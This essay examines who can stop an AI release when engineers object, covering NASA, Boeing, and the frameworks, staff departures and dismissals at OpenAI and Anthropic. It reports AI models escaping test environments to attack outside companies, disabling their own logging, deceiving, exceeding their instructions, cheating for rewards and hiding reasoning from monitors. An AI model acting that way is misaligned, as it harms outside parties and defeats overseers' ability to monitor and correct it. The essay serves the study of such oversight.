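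The public evidence about OpenAI is unusually detailed, but that does not mean the company is unusually careless. Yang adds that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their own advanced systems got out of test environments and attacked outside computers without the companies' knowledge. Those disclosures show that poor containment is a problem across the industry, but not whether staff had warned anyone or whether a deadline was the reason nobody fixed the problem first.

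### If a less careful rival is waiting

Managers who release a system over engineers' safety objections often have a better argument than their own financial gain. If a careful company waits, its users may switch to a careless competitor, and the delay could do more harm than the fault the engineers found.

Whether it would depends on how many users leave and how much worse the rival is. Suppose the new assistant would cause 2 serious incidents a year per 1,000 users if the company released it now, and 1 if it first spent two weeks on repairs. A rival's product causes 4. If a share x of users switches to the rival because of the delay, the average number of incidents per 1,000 users is:

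(1 − x) × 1 + x × 4 = 1 + 3x

This is less than 2 if x is below one third, so the delay reduces harm unless more than a third of users leave for good. If the repairs would only cut incidents from 2 to 1.8, the limit falls to about 9%. The argument is therefore reasonable for small faults in a market where users switch products quickly, but weak for serious faults, because few products lose a third of their users in two weeks.

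It also assumes that the company's decision won't change the rival's behavior. Bloomberg's account of Google suggests that it can, since ChatGPT's release led Google, which had been cautious, to hurry and to lower at least one of its standards. A product head who releases early for fear of a rival may lead the rival's product head to do the same.

Any company can also believe it is more careful than its rivals. Some Google employees believed Bard was safer than competing chatbots, while others thought it dangerous. A manager who justifies a release by saying that rivals are less careful should be able to name the rival, say what it does worse, and preferably show test results for both products. Boeing could hardly have made this argument, because nothing in the House Committee's findings suggests that Airbus was building a less safe aircraft.

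Being late does hurt companies, but starting behind OpenAI evidently did not put Google out of contention. By late 2025, The Wall Street Journal was describing OpenAI as racing to fend Google off. Google had hurried after its code red, though, so its recovery does not show that it could have taken its time.

Too much caution inside a company can also be harmful, because engineers who cannot use a model are unlikely to find its faults. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's engineers often had trouble getting access to its most advanced models and tried out ideas on other companies' models instead.

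### Finding faults by releasing early

Some people at Google wanted to release new technology as soon as possible because public feedback would improve it faster. An OpenAI update in April 2025 partly supports their view. It made the company's model too flattering, and users quickly noticed the problem, which the company's formal tests had missed.

Releasing early to find faults works only if users can see the faults, the first harms are small, and the company acts on what it learns. The 737 MAX met none of these conditions. The aircraft carried passengers for 17 months before the first crash, which killed 189 people and exposed the danger of MCAS. The FAA's head of aviation safety then told members of Congress that the crash was a "one off" and blamed the pilots. Boeing and the FAA kept the MAX in service until after a second crash, which killed 157.

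AI models are moving further from these conditions as they become more capable. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a fault harmed an outside company before there was any release to learn from. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a safety employee who had resigned from OpenAI argued that its fast-paced culture made failures more likely and that the "time for trial and error is over". This is one person's opinion, and it goes too far for a chatbot that is slightly rude or bad at arithmetic, but it is more persuasive for a model that can break into other companies' computers.

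The logging fault in the example is somewhere in between. Its consequences may be minor, but without a record, customers cannot report them. The product head could change that by keeping a second record in a separate system that the assistant cannot reach. If engineers can build that system by Monday, he can keep his date and the company will at least find out what happens when the assistant switches off its logging. If they need two weeks, he faces the same delay the researcher asked for.

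## Who has the power to stop a release

If the product head still wants to release the assistant on Monday, the researcher gains little by explaining the three failures again. To stop him, she needs someone with more power than him or a rule he can't change by Friday.

A company can let engineers advise the person who decides or give them a veto. It can also set a threshold in advance, such as a test score that stops a release without anyone having to object. Suppose engineers object to 100 releases and are right about 20 of them. A manager who only takes their advice delays 8 of the dangerous releases and 8 of the harmless ones. Engineers with a veto delay 16 dangerous releases and 24 harmless ones. The veto therefore adds 24 delays, 8 of them to dangerous releases. If each delay costs $500,000 and removes the danger, the veto pays for itself if the average dangerous release would do more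 than $1.5 million of damage (24 × $500,000 ÷ 8).

In an invented example, a threshold might delay 9 dangerous releases and only 4 harmless ones. It would catch nearly every danger that someone had thought to test for and miss the rest, including the researcher's three failures. Real companies mix the methods, for example by granting a veto that the chief executive can override, which makes it partly advice.

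### NASA's independent technical authority

After the loss of Columbia, the accident board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, a body of engineers whose approval the shuttle programme would need. These engineers would control the technical requirements, and only they could waive them. They would decide what counted as an anomaly and check for themselves that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund them directly, and they would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

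Under such rules, the booster manager Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint before the Challenger accident, and shuttle managers would have had to call falling foam an anomaly before the Columbia accident.

NASA first gave these powers to senior engineers who answered to its chief engineer. In 2006 it moved most of the work to its field centres, where engineering, safety and medical staff still have a line of authority separate from the project's. If they and a project manager cannot agree, either side can take the dispute to the next level, up to the Administrator, who heads NASA and makes the final decision.

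In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned parts of the fuel tank's insulation that might shed foam. Michael Griffin, the Administrator and an engineer himself, overruled them and decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objection but did not fight the decision, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

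The safe return does not prove that Griffin was right. NASA's technical authority could not stop him, but it made sure that when he overruled the engineers, he knew who disagreed with him, why, and what would happen to the crew if they were right. By contrast, Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme in 1986, never heard about the argument over Challenger's O-rings.

### Starliner, August 2024

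Astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the space station in June 2024 on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Helium leaked on the way, and five of the capsule's 28 manoeuvring thrusters shut down as it approached. The crew and flight controllers got four working again. Engineers then spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground and arguing about whether Starliner could safely bring the astronauts home.

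Boeing thought its Starliner capsule could safely bring astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams home from the International Space Station. Some of NASA's engineers did not trust the predictions of how its thrusters would behave during the return, and NASA officials publicly admitted that their teams disagreed. On 24 August 2024, Administrator Bill Nelson announced that Starliner would return empty and that the astronauts would come back in a capsule built by Boeing's competitor, SpaceX. Starliner landed safely two weeks later. Wilmore and Williams, who had expected to be away for about eight days, got home in March 2025.

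In the Starliner decision, the people who wanted to use the spacecraft had to show it was safe, whereas in the Challenger teleconference the engineers had to show that launching was unsafe. Nobody had shown that Starliner's thrusters would fail, but NASA treated its uncertainty as a reason not to rely on them. NASA also had another spacecraft available, while the only alternative for Columbia's managers would have been a dangerous rescue. Choosing SpaceX embarrassed Boeing and kept two people in orbit for months, but it did not strand them.

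NASA's own investigation report, published in February 2026, reflects much less well on the agency than the decision does. NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators found that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions, and that arguments over the return had led to unprofessional behaviour. Some staff told them that managers had dismissed views that did not support the outcome the managers wanted. NASA had also let a crew fly on Starliner without knowing the root cause of thruster faults on earlier uncrewed flights.

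The engineers' doubts did not prevent the launch in June, but they prevailed in August. NASA staff had had a formal right to dissent for twenty years, yet some still did not feel free to use it. A company that copied NASA's rules would still need managers who could listen to an objection without losing their temper.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only superficially resembles NASA's technical authority. It reviews test results for every model that the company's Preparedness Framework covers, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and recommends whether to release. But the chief executive or a designate makes the final decision and also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve renewable one-year terms. The chief executive can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The framework's decision-making rules do not reserve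 a seat for the people who ran the tests.

Technical staff at OpenAI can therefore advise on a release but not block it. They can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may limit their access to highly sensitive information. They can also report a suspected breach of the framework.

The objection raised by the researcher in the example might fall outside OpenAI's framework. The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that switches off its own logging comes closest to "Undermining Safeguards", which OpenAI lists as an area for further research, without thresholds that would delay a release. The framework mentions a log that nobody can edit, which is almost the repair the product head could make by Monday, but only as an illustration of a possible safeguard.

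OpenAI's board has more power. Under the framework, it can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured further powers for the committee when they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. The committee, now part of the nonprofit that oversees the company, can require new safeguards or halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring. In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

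The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Sworn testimony about real delays is better evidence than a written policy, but outsiders do not know which models he meant or what worried the committee.

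Not For Private Gain also describes weaknesses. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have full-time oversight staff. In September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter still sat on the company's board as well. A director who has just approved a launch date on one board may not be the best person to question it on the other.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. Under this framework, the company will not release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. Someone has to judge what is acceptable, so the limit is not automatic. The document refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides.

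### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must approve the relevant releases, has something closer to a veto. In 2024, the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder. Unlike the product head, Kaplan can read the evidence behind most objections. But he is not independent in the Columbia board's sense, because as a co-founder he gains when the company's models sell. Other researchers cannot block a release, but they can try to persuade the officer, or use the anonymous channel if they think someone has broken the policy.

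The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are above the officer. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose most of its directors. This gives the trust a lot of influence over several years, but it doesn't give a researcher anyone to call at short notice.

A company can also change its thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that one company's pause would do little good if its rivals carried on. OpenAI's framework includes a narrower exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise. Nobody outside the company can enforce these thresholds, but having to announce a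 change gives them some protection by making the change more awkward.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, staff write a safety case when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance committee has to find it adequate before the model is released. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team reviews the evidence and can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Technical staff advise at both companies, but neither framework gives them a veto.

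xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied more on numbers in its August 2025 policy. To be fit for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty. Staff do not need courage to apply a rule like that, and a manager needs no technical knowledge to read the result. However, a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass. Staff who thought that was too often could again only advise.

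### How outsiders rated the policies

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published ratings of twelve companies' safety frameworks, using criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion, quoted the passage supporting each score and explained their reasoning, making 780 judgements in all. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

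Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies in four areas. One was governance, which included decision-making, audit, board oversight and risk culture. The median company scored 20% on governance. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most of them could improve a great deal by adopting practices that other companies already use. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto.

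This method is poorly suited to measuring whether people speak up, because the scores depend on whether a document contains a commitment, not on how good the commitment is or whether staff trust it. A company could earn points for promising to protect people who raise concerns even if its engineers had all seen a colleague suffer for doing so. It would also earn no points for having engineers who argued with the chief executive every week, unless it had a written policy about raising concerns.

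### The India test

In 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases of their most powerful models. Late that year, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India without the board's approval. The search engine used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand. According to Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, an OpenAI director learned of the test from an employee after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

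The joint board formally had more power than OpenAI's current advisory group, because a release needed its approval. But Microsoft ran the search engine and could start the test without asking the board. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone overruled an objection. The people who might have objected apparently did not hear about the test in time.

A company can guard against this by building the veto into its software. Many engineering teams already use systems that block a code change until a second engineer approves it. The researcher's company could similarly block the release of a new version to customers until the head of testing signs off. This would prevent the product head from releasing a version because he forgot to ask her, though he could still ask the chief executive to override her.

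### Astra and the pause of August 2026

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI reported the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

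For this level, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards, according to a passage quoted by Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. In practice, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

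OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected to update it before any of its models became Critical, but it had not done so. The company acted because of the threshold, but its leaders had to decide how much action was enough while customers waited for the model. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed "a little longer" to release it safely, "but hopefully not too long", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

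On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to both the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's possible rating. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, links the pause only to the attack. The attack therefore seems to have been the main cause of the training pause, while the possible rating explains the extra restrictions on Astra.

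After the attack, OpenAI isolated its research systems better and extended its monitoring to tests like the ones nobody had watched in July. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The two employees who had warned executives about monitoring months earlier were therefore asking for something expensive, and OpenAI agreed to pay for it only after its models had attacked another company.

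Outsiders were also pressing OpenAI. In July, several AI safety experts told Nolan that the models behind the attack seemed to have already reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not answer her questions about the rating. House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand answers about rogue agents, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Nobody at OpenAI has publicly said this pressure affected the pause, but it would have made continuing as before much harder to defend.

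Staff may have had more influence than their formal powers suggest. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Freedman is an outsider, so this is an informed guess. If he is right, the threat of resignation gave researchers a power that no safety framework mentions. It would work best for people who are hard to replace, and junior testers could hardly rely on it.

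On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first announcement. In a test of attempts to trick the model into forbidden hacking work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack and run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did.

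These improvements suggest that the safety work helped. But OpenAI designed the tests, decided what counted as sufficient and stood to earn money from the release, roles the Columbia board had wanted to keep apart.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

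Deception is not one of the three capabilities that OpenAI's framework tracks, so the model had no published deception threshold to fail. But the framework requires a model with Critical capabilities to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour, and one way to meet that requirement is to show that the model has given very few signs of deception. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as its predecessor, its deceptiveness would have undermined that argument. Safety staff could then have cited the requirement, but under the framework Altman or someone he had designated still had to judge how much deception was too much.

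Jain describes the model's behaviour but not any argument among the staff. Her colleagues may have agreed at once, or an engineer may have spent weeks persuading them. The attack on Hugging Face was also recent, and a model that exceeded its instructions would have reminded everyone of it, so a similar result a year earlier might have led to a different decision.

It was also easier for OpenAI to say no because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so its customers already had a new model to use. NASA had a similar alternative in 2024, when SpaceX could bring the astronauts home. The product head should find out whether his large customer could start on Monday with the old version of the assistant. If it could, he would be choosing between two versions, and delaying the new one would be much less disruptive than postponing the whole launch.

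### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Thresholds work only if someone competent measures the models against them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two sides agree on much of what changed. Senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI says these research leaders report to Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team for about five months, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

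Under this arrangement, a specialist who works beside the engineers may notice a problem sooner than a central safety team, where people can file warnings and forget them. But the specialist also sees every day how much a delay would hurt colleagues. If Jain decides on the specialists' pay and promotion, they may be independent enough to report bad news. If the head of a product team does, the company has given up much of what the Columbia board recommended.

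OpenAI rated Astra Critical and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after the reported change, so the new structure did not prevent either decision. But both decisions came soon after a scandal, when leaders had unusual reasons to be careful, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would do in a quieter year with a rival about to launch.

### Outside reviewers

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce had begun to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover secure work on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and how to handle disputes. The discussions with employees may matter most for safety objections, because an engineer whose manager has dismissed her concern could describe it to someone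 who has no say over her career.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. On well-specified tasks, they were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In another review that month, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

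On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so METR's findings may not have affected the decision. But METR had seen the company's data and publicly disagreed with its report, something few of the company's engineers could have done without risking their jobs.

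But METR could not stop a release, and Anthropic controlled what the public saw. The company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying publishing it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement, much as the product head has to trust the researcher's.

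## What happens after an objection is refused

On Friday afternoon, the product head tells the researcher that the assistant will launch on Monday. The researcher still thinks he is wrong about the three failures. She can accept the decision, try again with colleagues, go over his head, resign, speak publicly or report the company to the government. The later options usually harm her more, and few are known to have reversed such a decision.

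### Accepting the decision or trying again

Accepting the decision costs her least, and she can still influence it if she puts her objection in writing first. In the earlier example, the product head had a 50% chance of losing $100,000 over a failure, and gained by giving up his $20,000 bonus only if the chance of failure was above 40%. If a dated memo raises the chance that someone traces the failure to him to 90%, that level falls to about 22%:

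$20,000 ÷ ($100,000 × 0.9) ≈ 22%

A written dissent may annoy the manager, because it looks like preparation for blaming him later. NASA avoids some of this by making written dissent routine. But the officials who objected to the 2006 Discovery launch could let it go ahead because the crew would have been able to shelter on the International Space Station. An AI engineer whose customers have no such refuge has more reason to keep objecting.

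People who repeat a refused objection usually stop soon. *Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (2013), by the University of Greenwich and the charity Public Concern at Work, examined 1,000 cases from the charity's advice line for British workers. In 83% of them, the worker had raised the concern no more than twice, and 74% of the workers said nobody had done anything about the problem. These figures overstate how often objections fail, because workers whose managers fix a problem at once rarely need an advice line.

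An objection raised a second time is more likely to succeed if it includes something new. If an engineer on another team reproduces the logging failures, the product head can change his mind without admitting that he misjudged the first report.

An engineer with allies is also harder to single out. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI development might speed up beyond anyone's ability to control it. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. It is fairly safe to sign something that senior leaders have also signed. But the signatories asked the US government to support international tools for slowing development and did not ask any company to hold back a model. A petition against a particular launch would put more pressure on the product head and expose its signatories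 to more risk.

### The board and the hotline

Ed Pierson had asked Boeing to pause 737 production before the first MAX crash. He testified that after the crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive in December 2018 and to its board in February 2019, and that the company did not act on his warnings. The second crash happened on 10 March 2019. Even if a pause would not have prevented it, his letter gave the board a second chance to ask what else managers had dismissed.

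Even when a board acts, it may not prevail. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman over governance rather than one unsafe release. Most of the staff threatened to quit, Altman returned within days, and most of the old board left, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The chair of OpenAI's current safety committee has testified that the committee has since asked for two delays, though nobody has said whether an employee's objection prompted either.

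The statistical evidence for hotlines is better. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, analysed more than a million reports that employees of US public companies made through NAVEX Global, a hotline provider. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

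A manager who sees many reports may therefore be running a healthier company than one who sees none. But Stubben and Welch did not assign hotlines at random, so good management may explain both the higher number of reports and the lower number of lawsuits. Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment, theft or accounting, which an investigator can check against a rule. The person who opens the researcher's report may understand its three unexplained test failures no better than the product head does.

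### How often retaliation follows

Estimates of retaliation depend heavily on whom researchers ask. For *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008), A. J. Brown and colleagues surveyed 7,663 public servants at 118 agencies, including many who had never reported anything. Of those who had reported wrongdoing in the public interest, 22% said managers or coworkers had treated them badly as a result. The survey covered only current employees, so it missed anyone whose agency had driven them out.

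In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who revealed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed.

The two figures are compatible because most of the Australian reports concerned ordinary workplace matters that never made the news, while the American employees had helped expose frauds that threatened whole companies. The researcher's risk is probably closer to 22% if she uses an internal channel and closer to 82% if she becomes publicly known for exposing a scandal. Both studies concern wrongdoing, though, and a manager may find an honest disagreement about risk easier to forgive because nobody has accused him of breaking a rule.

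Outside attention can also protect an objector. After Allan McDonald told the Rogers Commission about the argument over Challenger's O-rings, Thiokol took away much of his responsibility. Members of Congress objected, and the company promoted him and put him in charge of redesigning the booster joint. Few AI researchers can count on similar attention from Congress.

### Resigning

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that threatening to quit makes managers listen, but that the people who care most about quality tend to quit first, which leaves the organisation with fewer critics.

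Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved his team and set up a safety and security committee the same month. The committee later gained the power to halt releases. Leike's resignation may have helped bring about this useful reform, but he did not get the priorities he had argued for.

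Others followed him. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the staff working on the safety of highly capable future AI fell from about 30 to 16 during 2024. He described the decline as people "individually giving up". He could not speak for everyone who left, and some of those who stayed continued similar work on other teams. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

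Public resignations continued in 2026. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for leaving. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig was more specific, objecting to the company's advertising plans and to ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. A manager could answer Hitzig's objections or change the plans, but could do little about Sharma's warning.

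In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that both were still working on more powerful models while preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had begun training one of these models on 28 August.

David Robinson, the safety employee who wrote that the time for trial and error was over, resigned from OpenAI soon afterwards and explained why in The Atlantic. He had worked there for three and a half years and says he led the writing of the public safety reports for its major launches. He argued that the company's failures were growing as its models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan as carefully as the people who run nuclear power plants or busy airports, and wrote that he had never met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

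Robinson wrote in an essay that perhaps he should have stayed at OpenAI to fight for change, but that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider it. He had come to think that much of the pressure for safety must come from outside. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay from TechCrunch's report.

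OpenAI replied that it holds models back when it needs to, and that it was improving security, monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. Days before the essay appeared, it had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports the first claim. But Robinson was criticising a culture rather than one refused objection, so a single withheld model does not show whether the criticism is right.

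A resignation therefore seems to work best as a threat, made while the company still has time to keep the person. If the researcher quits on Friday, the assistant will still launch on Monday, and the next launch meeting will have one fewer person who understands the logging failures.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Until 2024, people who left OpenAI were not necessarily free to criticise it. In May that year, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth. After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the terms. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from their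 promises.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that suppress criticism about risk and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to retaliate against people who went public after internal channels had failed. They noted that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal activity.

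Platformer criticized the signatories for offering few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. Microsoft denied this at first but later confirmed it.

OpenAI also created an anonymous hotline for its staff. Objecting publicly thus changed the rules about who could speak, though the company was already embarrassed at the time. Nobody has linked the letter to a change in any particular release.

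### The adult mode dispute

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for adults. When people criticised the plan, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, opposed the feature inside the company.

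OpenAI fired Beiermeister in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by TechSpot. The stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone, as Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s "Adult Mode"* also reports.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right. An executive can oppose a product and also mistreat a colleague, and a company can use a real complaint as a pretext to remove a critic. It would help to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives over similar findings. Her colleagues mostly lack this information too, so even if OpenAI's account is true, some may conclude that opposing the chief executive's favourite project is dangerous.

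In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. Beiermeister, who had objected to it, had lost her job about two months earlier. Her objection may have contributed to the decision, but the company had also faced public criticism since the day it announced the feature. Beiermeister worked on policy, and a nontechnical manager can follow an argument about erotica and children much more easily than one about a model's logs.

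### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees who it said had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported an allegation that they shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026).

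The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their side a week later in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for such investigations at the time, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

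Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI answered that a thorough investigation had found clear violations and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he had learned only that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

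Neither side has published the messages. The researchers have an interest in describing their conduct as normal, and OpenAI has an interest in describing it as clearly forbidden. A company must be able to protect its secrets, including details that would help someone attack its models. But if Korbak and colleagues are right that the rules were still changing, staff could not have known exactly what was allowed.

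The letter's signatories asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR. But by November, METR was among the outside groups working inside OpenAI. The company had promised such access before the dismissals, so the letter may not have been the reason for it.

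No account shows that any of the three was overruled after objecting to a particular release. Their case matters to the researcher in the example because she might want METR's opinion on her three failures. She should get written permission before asking METR.

### Anonymous warnings to the press

An employee who wants to warn the public and keep her job can talk to a reporter anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, draws on anonymous accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

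The sources' technical reasons were that more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, and that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning from monitors or wrote a misleading "cover story". Staff with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

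OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow or hold back models even when that was costly, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. It also pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since unreleased models carried it out.

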